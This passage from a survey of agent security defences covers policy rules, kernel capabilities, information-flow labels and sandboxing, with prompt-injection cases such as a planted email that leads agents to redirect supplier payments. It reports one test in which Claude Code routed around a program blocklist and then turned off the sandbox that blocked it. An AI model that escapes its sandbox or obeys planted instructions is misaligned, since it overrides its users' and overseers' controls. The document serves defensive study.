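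Shavit also had a reasoning model review the calls that the audit still flagged. The reviewer did not receive the tools' results, so text planted there couldn't reach it directly, though an agent may copy such text into a call's arguments. The reviewer cleared about a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the 226 harmful ones.

All of these figures come from replaying the logs of an older GPT-4o agent. In a replay, a blocked agent can't look for another way to carry out the attack or finish the user's task, so the figures may overstate security and probably overstate how often the user's task fails. Shavit tried a small live test with GPT-5.2, but the agent followed none of the planted instructions in 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent.

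A simpler defence supplied with AgentDojo did nearly as well. It asks a model to pick the relevant tools before the agent starts, and hides the rest. In live runs with the same GPT-4o agent, it held attack success to 6.5% with no loss of utility. Utility may have held up partly because an agent doesn't waste steps trying to use tools it never sees.

### Turning written rules into checks

Many limits on an agent come from an organisation rather than from the user's request. An airline, for example, may forbid changes to its cheapest tickets. Companies usually have such rules in writing already, and many paste them into the agent's prompt. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that converts these written rules into checks on tool calls, once, before the agent starts work.

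NOMOS has a language model read each clause and propose rules, choosing from a fixed set of conditions. Ordinary code then looks for rules that can't work. It found such defects in 29 of the 79 rules proposed for an airline and 7 of the 53 for a shop. For example, the shop's policy told agents to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. These included the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status. NOMOS repairs or discards such rules, because the enforcement software would apply them exactly as written.

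Some rules pass these checks even though they have the wrong meaning. To find them, NOMOS replays earlier conversations and counts how often each rule would have interfered with successful work. In a trial with a phone company's policy, one rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations, because the model had reversed a clause telling agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment.

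Yu and colleagues tested the finished rules on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Among tool calls that changed a booking or an order, the share that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline's starting figure drops to 36.8% if the policy is read as letting a single "yes" from the customer cover several changes. With the rules on, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, but it completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without them. That gain could be chance, but it was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed on every one of two, three or four attempts.

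AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of rules for each suite. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, an open model.

| Suite | Attack success, without → with rules | Utility, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

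The Slack agent completed only three of its 21 tasks under the rules, which forbade it to act on any person, channel or web address that the user hadn't named. Most Slack tasks involve finding those by reading messages. Banking customers more often name the payee or have paid them before, so a similar rule interferes less with banking tasks.

The researchers wrote these policies themselves, and they designed parts of the system with every suite except banking in mind. A company writing rules without knowing the attacks might leave more gaps. Despite the zero for banking, in 8 of 288 runs the agent made a payment that the planted text had asked for, but sent it to someone the user had paid before. The rules permit that, and AgentDojo doesn't count it as a success for the attacker.

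### A kernel that refuses the call

The checks described so far run in ordinary software around the agent. If an attacker takes over the agent's program, for instance through a malicious plugin, a check inside that program may no longer run. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) moved the tool list into the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can reach. This kernel, seL4, is unusually small, and its developers have proved mathematically that it enforces its access rules in certain configurations.

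Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and grant the right to use it. Capabilities would have prevented the accident at Tymshare in which a compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no capability for the billing file could not have given it one.

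Alhindi ran a GPT-4o-mini agent as an isolated program on the seL4 microkernel, with a separate channel to each AgentDojo function. The kernel refuses a function call unless the agent holds the capability for that function's channel, whatever the model outputs. The experiment used 37 ordinary tasks and 249 attack cases from the banking and Slack suites, and ran each case three times, for 747 attack runs per set-up.

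When the agent had capabilities for every function, attacks succeeded in 358 of the 747 runs (48%). When it had capabilities only for the functions each task needed, they succeeded in 52 (7%). The prompt listed every function in both set-ups, so the difference came from the kernel, not from the functions listed in the prompt. While under attack, the restricted agent attempted 2,095 calls to functions for which it had no capability, and the kernel refused them all.

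Utility without an attack fell from 68% to 58%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size. Some loss is plausible because the model could see functions it wasn't allowed to use and sometimes tried to call one.

A misled model doesn't always make every call an attack requires, so Alhindi also ran a harsher test, in which a script replaced the model. The script did the user's task and then made every call needed for the attacker's goal. With all functions available, the attack succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With the restricted set, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) and 67 got through.

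Every attack that succeeded in either test used only functions that the user's task also needed, because the kernel blocks any attack that requires a function not granted for the task. For example, an agent needs the function `send_money` to pay a user's bill. The capability for that function covers every recipient, so the kernel also lets the agent pay an attacker. About half of the successful attacks on the restricted model worked this way.

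A rule limiting who can be paid could stop many of these payments, and Alhindi suggests adding such rules in a separate component that no agent can bypass. The kernel and these rules would then cover different attacks. A developer could also narrow the capability by writing a small program that pays one supplier and giving the agent access only to that program.

The 7% is a best case because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's reference solution, which lists the functions a correct answer uses. Nobody has such a list for a real request. The experiment used one model and two of AgentDojo's four suites, and it ran on emulated hardware in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover. Fixing the permissions before the system starts also let Alhindi analyse the combined access of a team of agents in advance.

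### Who writes the policy, and when?

An agent's permissions are harder to write than a phone app's. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can check that list against the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) points out that a general-purpose agent has no fixed program to check. The permissions it should have depend on a request that hasn't been made when the developer writes the list.

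One example is a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers share code and discuss problems. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different policy, but its prompt already contains text that strangers wrote on the page. The system can clear the prompt and start again, which is safe but loses everything the agent has learned. Otherwise it has to work out the new permissions while the prompt may contain an attack.

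The rules also have to distinguish actions by what they do. A browser agent works by clicking and typing, but a rule about where on the screen it may click would be useless as soon as the page changed. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, since a request to post a comment differs from one to delete a project.

A policy drafted from the user's request avoids untrusted text, but many requests leave out the detail the policy most needs. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking suite, with Gemma as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Two tasks accounted for 12 of the 16 remaining successful attacks. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month". The request doesn't name the payee, so a policy based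 on it can't restrict the recipient and doesn't block the attacker's account number.

The NOMOS rule for banking, which allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before, stopped the attacker in both tasks. But in one of them, the payee's account number appears only in the bill, so the rule also blocked the genuine payment.

Several people can share the writing of the policy. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) propose in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that whoever is responsible for a data source should set the most that any agent may do with it. An agent's developer can then narrow that access but not widen it. The rules apply to individual records and fields as well as to tools. For example, an agent that summarises one project's issues might log in with an account that can read every project. The software removes the other projects' records,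 and any secret fields, before the results reach the model.

The limits were tested on simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow, in 3,621 trials with four models. In the main comparison, they reduced the share of runs that exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share of runs that did useful work without breaking a rule rose by about 22 percentage points, so many of the tasks that the unrestricted agents completed must have involved a violation. The limits didn't prevent every leak, because in four runs the agent worked out a protected value that the software had never shown it.

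This division of labour would help when a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about next week's holiday without naming them. The company could let the assistant email only company staff and any address the user types. The assistant could compile a list from recent meetings, and the user could approve it once before the software adds those names to the policy. A planted calendar entry might then put the wrong colleague on the list, but not a stranger. Regular collaborators at other firms would not be told unless the user remembered to type their addresses.

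## Which combinations of access are dangerous, and how are they found?

The same tool can be safe in one agent and dangerous in another, depending on what else the agent can reach. For example, an agent can leak the contents of a mailbox only if it can both read the mail and send data out. Developers therefore have to check all of an agent's access as a whole, and if several agents work together, the combined access of the group.

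### The lethal trifecta

Under the test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The email assistant meets all three conditions once it can search and send email.

A single tool can supply the whole combination. For example, GitHub's official connector for agents could read public bug reports and private projects, and could publish proposed code changes. A stranger could write one of those bug reports, and a proposed change could expose private code.

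According to Willison, companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. That doesn't protect users who combine tools from several companies, because no single company controls the result. He advises those users to avoid the combination entirely.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

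- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change state (delete a file or make a payment, for example) or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check must replace that approval. A new session starts with an empty prompt, so it contains none of the earlier text.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. The Rule of Two also covers an agent that follows a planted instruction to delete files, even if no data leaks. Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two for that reason in *New prompt injection papers*.

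Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways:

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone else |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It runs in a test environment | Help with the real mailbox |
| Changing state or communicating | It writes only to trusted recipients, or the user checks each draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

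An agent can sometimes switch between these set-ups within a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can't switch back, because its prompt may now hold both an attacker's instructions and private data.

### Objections to the rule

One objection is that an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. If it reads untrusted text and can change things, it may do damage without seeing private data. The diagram published with the rule originally labelled such pairs "safe", and the label is now "lower risk". The reply to the objection is that the second property covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter much. This answers the objection, but developers must still decide which systems count as sensitive.

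Another objection is that many useful assistants need all three properties, such as one that answers a stranger's question using information in the user's mailbox. The rule then depends on human approval, which proved a weak safeguard in Anthropic's experiment. Meta accepts that users may approve requests without checking them, and that the rule works poorly for background jobs because nobody is there to ask. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other defences.

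It can also be hard to tell which input is untrusted. A friend may forward a stranger's email, and a customer database may contain whatever people typed into a web form. Untrusted text can outlast a session, for example in Gemini's long-term memory, so each session may appear to follow the rule while the attacker's text passes from one to the next.

### A team that breaks the rule

Text can pass between agents in the same way. Alhindi, who used the seL4 kernel to limit agents' tools, also built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The coordinator talks to the user and maintains the bank's list of payees. The other agents read email, check invoices, approve payments and make them.

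| Agent | Rule of Two properties | How email text can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Untrusted input | It reads the inbox |
| Invoice | Private data, changing state | Messages from the email agent |
| Coordinator | Private data, changing state | Messages from the invoice agent |
| Approval | Private data, changing state | Notes in a shared ledger |
| Payment | Private data, changing state | Notes in a shared ledger |

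Every agent follows the rule when considered alone. To test the team, Alhindi wrote a program that draws an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first can write something the second reads, either in a message or through a shared tool. The program then follows the arrows to find R(U), the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P), the set that private data can reach. The team fails if

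there is an agent a in R(U) ∩ R(P) that can change state.

Here, every agent except the email agent meets that condition. The program takes its arrows from the specification that the kernel enforces, so the agents can't use a path that the test missed. A hand-drawn diagram wouldn't guarantee this.

The test shows where text could travel, but not whether a model would pass it on or obey it. Alhindi therefore ran the team 40 times with a malicious email in the mailbox. The email came from a supplier's usual address and contained a genuine invoice and a request for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The user asked the coordinator only to process the mailbox.

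The note reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the supplier's account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program with no language model. The parser extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email, or reports that the email isn't an invoice. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. Forty clean runs could still occur with a failure rate of about 7%, so the better reason for confidence is that the design removes the path. But the test assumes that the parser works, so the team would still pass if a faulty parser let a whole sentence through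 as a supplier's name.

The figures of 23 and 7 come from one team, one email and one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they are weak evidence of how often other teams would fail. The parser works only because this team needs a few fixed details. A team that summarises customers' complaints needs the text itself, so its designer would have to remove private data or the ability to act from the agents that the text reaches, or cut the links between them. The test also requires a team whose members and links are fixed in advance.

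*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which follows such paths while the agents run. Developers label each agent, tool and database, and write rules about which paths to allow, which to block and when to ask the user. The rules cover a confused deputy inside a team, where one agent's message leads a second agent, which has more access, to misuse that access. The researchers assumed that the tools themselves were trustworthy, and no attack succeeded in their tests.

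### Labels that travel with data

A test of the whole team makes no distinction among the data an agent handles, so the coordinator fails the test because email text could reach it, even during a task that involves no email. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, is more precise. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels over to anything made from that data, and checks them before each tool call. Christodorescu and colleagues studied 11 real attacks on agents and found that most violated the principle of secure information flow.

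*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by researchers at Microsoft, uses one label for trust and another for secrecy. Combined data is trusted only if all of its sources were trusted. The secrecy label lists who may read the data, and combined data keeps only the readers that all its sources share:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one document, and Ben, Chen and Dana may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. A more detailed trust label can list everyone who might have written the data. Those lists grow when data is combined, since any of the writers could have influenced the result.

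The software can't easily tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so by default it gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes two rules for refusing a tool call. The trusted-action rule refuses a consequential call if untrusted data could have influenced it. The permitted-flow rule refuses to send data unless every recipient is already allowed to read it:

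recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The permitted-flow rule stops the agent from sending private data to an attacker, though the attacker can still influence the agent. A developer can require a call to pass both rules or accept it if it passes either one.

### One summary in the email assistant

Suppose the user asks the email and calendar assistant to summarise recent messages about Project A and send the summary to Ben. The search finds one message from Ana, whom the company trusts, and one from a stranger. As in the Microsoft tests, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

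| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's message to the user and Ben | Yes | User, Ana, Ben |
| The stranger's message to the user | No | User, stranger |
| A summary of both | No | User |

If one model reads both messages and then chooses the next step, its output has the same label as the summary. Suppose the stranger's message causes the model to try to forward Ana's message to the stranger. Both rules block the call, because untrusted text influenced it and the stranger isn't permitted to read Ana's message. But both rules also block sending the summary to Ben, which the user asked for, because the model chose that call after reading untrusted text and Ben wasn't a permitted reader of the stranger's message.

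Microsoft's FIDES avoids this by having a quarantined model write the summary and storing it, with its label, in an opaque variable. The planning model's decision to email Ben then depends only on trusted data, so the call passes the trusted-action rule. If the developer allows calls that pass either rule, Ben gets the summary. The stranger may still have made the summary misleading.

The labels also don't track what an agent reveals through its choice of actions. If the agent sends a colleague a routine message only when the user's calendar contains a hospital appointment, the colleague can infer the appointment from the message's arrival. Preventing every such leak would require blocking almost any outward action after the agent has read something private, and FIDES isn't designed to do that.

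### How FIDES performed

Microsoft researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. In their hand-corrected results, an ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions. FIDES with its label checks turned off carried out 21, because the planning model could still open the variables and read the text in them. With the checks on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any.

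The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a company labelling its own data would have no such guide. The share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack shows the cost:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
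| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent lost most of its usefulness in banking and Slack when checks were added, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. In travel, the ordinary agent lost nothing, because many of the tools could run after it had read untrusted text as long as no secrets leaked. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. FIDES's travel score rose to 68% with the stronger o1 model.

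Some of the remaining failures happen because the rules work as intended. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A system that doesn't act on untrusted instructions can't complete those tasks unless someone confirms that the file can be trusted.

### Keeping apps apart

Untrusted text can also come from the apps that an assistant uses. IsolateGPT, an earlier research system, runs each app in its own isolated environment with its own language model. A central hub receives the user's request. In the hub, a planning model lists the relevant apps, and a second model calls them one at a time, reads each result and decides what to do next. Apps can exchange data only through the hub.

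*ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, found that the hub itself was vulnerable. Its planning model relied on the apps' descriptions of themselves, and its second model processed their raw output. In tests with two apps that calculate taxi fares, a malicious app could keep its competitor out of the plan, make the hub report a false fare for the competitor, or stop the task altogether. These attacks worked through the hub and did not break the isolation between the apps.

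ACE, the replacement that Li and colleagues built, first writes a plan from the user's request alone, as a short program in a restricted form of Python that calls imaginary apps. A model then compares each imaginary app with each installed app separately, so one app's description can't affect whether the system picks another. While the plan runs, the software handles each app's output as a value of a fixed type, and no model reads it to decide the next step. A malicious app can still give a false fare for itself, but it can't change the competitor's.

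ACE can check a plan's labels before running any of it, because the whole plan already exists. It rejects a plan that would pass bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data. A plan can also leak a secret through its choice of next step, so when that choice depends on a secret, ACE gives the secret's label to anything set in that step. Li and colleagues caution that they can't prove these checks catch every leak, because Python is too complex.

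ACE prevented all three attacks on the hub. It also blocked all 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, whichever model it used. In 2,000 trials on the ASB benchmark, it called an attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's request and not because of a planted instruction.

Utility depended more on the model. On InjecAgent, ACE used the expected app in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o but about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. These scores don't show whether the answers were right, because the benchmark's apps are crude simulations. In a more realistic test that checked the final result, ACE with GPT-4.1 got 95% of tasks right with one tool, 80% when it had to choose among 26 simple tools, and 85.7% when it had to query a small database.

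ACE handles only one request at a time, so it can't yet carry on a conversation. Ji and colleagues measured a drop of up to 34% in IsolateGPT's task success compared with an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT also wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate tasks that used several tools.

### The cost of spreading labels

Labels become more restrictive as an agent works. Each new source can make the combined data less trusted or shorten the list of people who may read it, and nothing reverses this automatically. A long task may therefore leave the agent with permission to do almost nothing. The system must then refuse useful work or ask the user to make an exception.

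*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons with unprotected agents exaggerate this drawback, since many real agents already ask for approval before consequential actions. It suggests that how often each design has to ask is a fairer measure. The paper introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the rules and must justify opening a variable before doing so. The results below are for AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, and the approvals are totals for the tasks each agent completed.

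| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals with o4-mini, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a test with simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the WASP tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

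Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it asks the user about data instead of actions. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential tool call. Once the agent has read the list, FIDES would need ten approvals. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email first, and then carry out all ten items without asking again.

Asking for approval less often should reduce approval fatigue, but it makes each answer matter more. A user who approves a list without noticing an item an attacker has added approves that item too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would stop any harmful action, so they didn't measure such mistakes.

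Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for secrecy, because whether private data may leave depends on who will receive it. A user might be willing to send the Project A summary to Ben but not to a supplier, so the agent has to ask the user about each message the rules don't already allow.

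## How is code written by a model confined when it has to run?

Suppose the user asks the email and calendar assistant for a chart of how many messages about Project A arrived each week. The model searches the mailbox, writes a short Python program to count the messages and draw the chart, and calls a tool that runs it. The developer left the send tool off the list for this request, but that now gives little protection, because a Python program can open a network connection itself and a planted email might lead the model to write one that does. Limits on arguments don't help either, because the code-running tool's argument is a whole program.

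Coding agents face this problem constantly because their main tool is a shell. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that they run commands with the user's own permissions.

Developers can approve some commands and block others by name, but what a command does also depends on its arguments, configuration files and the other programs it starts. OpenAI's Codex used to let one Git command run without approval because its name suggested that it only displayed information. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported that the command could do more, and OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Lists of forbidden programs have a similar weakness. The industry group CoSAI (2026) cites a test in which Claude Code found another way to run a program on such a list. When a sandbox then blocked it, the agent turned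 the sandbox off. CoSAI concludes that something other than the agent has to enforce the isolation.

Every program depends on the operating system's kernel to open a file or connect to the network, so a limit enforced by the kernel applies whatever command or programming language the model uses. According to Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, such a limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

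### Which kernel the code talks to

A program's request to the kernel is a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in what receives those calls.

A process sandbox starts a program with a set of restrictions, which the kernel enforces on that program and any others it starts. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, and Linux users can use a tool called bubblewrap. Both can hide files, make folders read-only and cut off the network, with almost no slowdown. But the sandboxed program still makes system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could let it escape.

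A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, and how well it isolates the program depends on how it is configured. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a strict example with no network, read-only files, few privileges and a cap on memory.

gVisor is a container system that adds a second kernel. An ordinary program, written from scratch to imitate Linux, receives the sandboxed program's system calls and answers them itself. If the sandboxed program asks for its own process number, for instance, gVisor looks it up in a private table without involving the real kernel. It sometimes has to make calls of its own to the real kernel, but it never passes the program's calls through. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would need to exploit both kernels at once to break out,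 and the two share no code.

The extra kernel doesn't slow pure calculation. Anthropic estimates that simple system calls take about twice as long, and that programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes much of the file delay to code that still needs improvement, so the delay may shrink. Programs also can't use any Linux feature that gVisor hasn't implemented.

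A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host with help from the processor. According to the University of Cambridge's guide for its developers, this is a much stronger boundary than a container, because programs have escaped containers through kernel flaws, whereas code in a virtual machine must first break through the virtualisation. Full virtual machines use more memory than containers and take time to start, though Firecracker, a stripped-down type, can start in under an eighth of a second. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the virtual machine's security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices.

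| Sandbox | Kernel that answers the program | Slowdown | Anthropic's rating of the isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | Very low | Good |
| Ordinary container | The host's | Low | Depends on the set-up |
| gVisor | gVisor's imitation of Linux | Medium to high | Excellent if set up correctly |
| Virtual machine | Its own | High | Excellent if set up correctly |

None of these limits what a program does with the access it has been given. An attacker who takes over a program inside gVisor gets everything that sandbox can reach. The designer therefore has to decide what goes into the sandbox as well as how strong to make it. The chart program needs only the dates of the messages, so the application can keep their text out of the sandbox.

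### Three products, three sandboxes

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it confines three of its products. Such accounts are uncommon, and Willison often complains that sandbox makers provide too little documentation for anyone to judge how far to trust their sandboxes.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, where files last only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from each other. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work directly on the user's own files.

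Claude Code runs on a programmer's machine. At first it relied on the user's approval alone, but within weeks Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue and added a sandbox based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Commands inside the sandbox can read files and write within the project folder, but by default they cannot use the network.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and many of its users can't read a shell command. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that didn't depend on users' approval, so it runs the code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access one settings folder and whatever folder the user selects. The user's folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

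| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
| Files within reach | Temporary ones | Reads widely, writes in the project folder | The selected folder and a settings folder |
| What the user must do | Nothing | Understand commands well enough to approve exceptions | Choose the folder |
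| Cost of isolation | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a virtual machine |

According to the current manual, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and many add-ons run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier may review the retry, or it may run without review.

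Administrators can close these gaps, for example by preventing Claude Code from starting without its sandbox. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a boundary, so that the file tools and add-ons are confined too.

### Where the agent loop runs

In Claude Code, the agent loop (the software that prompts the model and carries out its tool calls) runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user can therefore cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

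Cowork's first version avoided this by running the loop inside the virtual machine with everything else, so that no program outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside, so Claude can now respond and help fix the fault. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to the code.

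That reasoning applies to code the agent writes but not to local MCP servers (add-on programs that supply an agent with tools), which Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine at about the same time. Some of them needed to communicate with other programs on the computer, and they were hard to inspect there. They now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

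Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a change that made Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for other companies, both safer and faster. The original design put the loop, the model's code and the access tokens in one container. To find the tokens, an attacker only had to plant an instruction that persuaded Claude to look around its own environment. Anthropic moved the loop out of the container and made the tokens unreachable from inside it. The median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by roughly 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might never use.

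### The 84% fall in permission requests

A sandbox limits what commands can reach, so an agent can run many of them without asking for permission. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* first reported an 84% fall in permission prompts, based on the company's internal use.

Anthropic gave the same number in May 2026, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* repeated it in July. No newer measurement seems to have replaced it, although the sandbox has changed a good deal since. The figure comes from people who work at an AI company, and other users may run more commands that need the network or files elsewhere on the machine.

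It also measures interruptions, not security. Anthropic hasn't reported how many of the eliminated requests would have been dangerous, or how many of the dangerous ones the sandbox would have contained. The argument for replacing some requests with a sandbox is that users approved nearly all requests anyway, so most of what they gave up was a weak safeguard.

### Controlling what leaves

In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet. Its traffic has to go through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks each site's name against a list of approved domains. The list starts empty. When a command needs a domain that isn't on the list, the user or the classifier usually decides whether to allow it, but a stricter setting refuses all such domains.

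Some programs, including most database tools, can't use a proxy, so they fail even when their destination is allowed. The user then has to run them outside the sandbox, where they have full access.

The proxy normally can't look inside encrypted traffic. It relies on the site name the program gives, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach sites that aren't on the list. A company that needs a stronger guarantee can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but this takes more work to set up and maintain.

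Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. A misled agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read. If only the network is restricted, the agent can alter other software on the machine and use that to reach the network.

After the exercise in which an Anthropic employee pasted in a disguised prompt, Anthropic's remedy was to block both access to the credentials file and the transfer. By default, however, the current sandbox lets commands read credential files unless the user lists them as off limits. With those settings, only the network limit could have stopped the transfer, and an employee who thought the task was routine might have approved the connection.

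One connection always stays open, because the agent has to send its prompts, including the text of files it has read, to the company that runs the model. CoSAI advises treating even this connection as a possible route for leaks.

### Keeping credentials outside

An agent often needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to fetch code or query a database. If the credential is in the sandbox, any code there can copy it, and a thief can keep using it after the session ends. Anthropic therefore recommends that a proxy outside the sandbox hold the credential. The agent sends its request without one, and the proxy checks the request, adds the credential and passes it on.

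The cloud version of Claude Code works this way with GitHub. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within a project) before attaching the real token. On a user's own machine, Claude Code can instead give commands a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to sites the user has named.

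A developer could also give the agent a token that permits very little. Anthropic decided this was not enough for Managed Agents, because it relies on guessing what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that guess gets less reliable as the models improve. Cowork combines the two methods. The user's main credentials stay in the computer's own password store, and the virtual machine gets a limited, single-session token that Anthropic can cancel separately.

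A proxy prevents theft of a credential but not misuse of it. A misled agent can still send a harmful request through the proxy, which will add the real token unless a rule, such as the check on the branch, forbids that request.

### What Anthropic's designs missed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. When a programmer opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder, but it was already processing some of the project's contents by then, including settings that could make it run commands. Anthropic had in effect assumed that files already on the user's computer were harmless to read. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing those contents. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

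A later flaw involved Cowork's list of approved domains, which had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without the model. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

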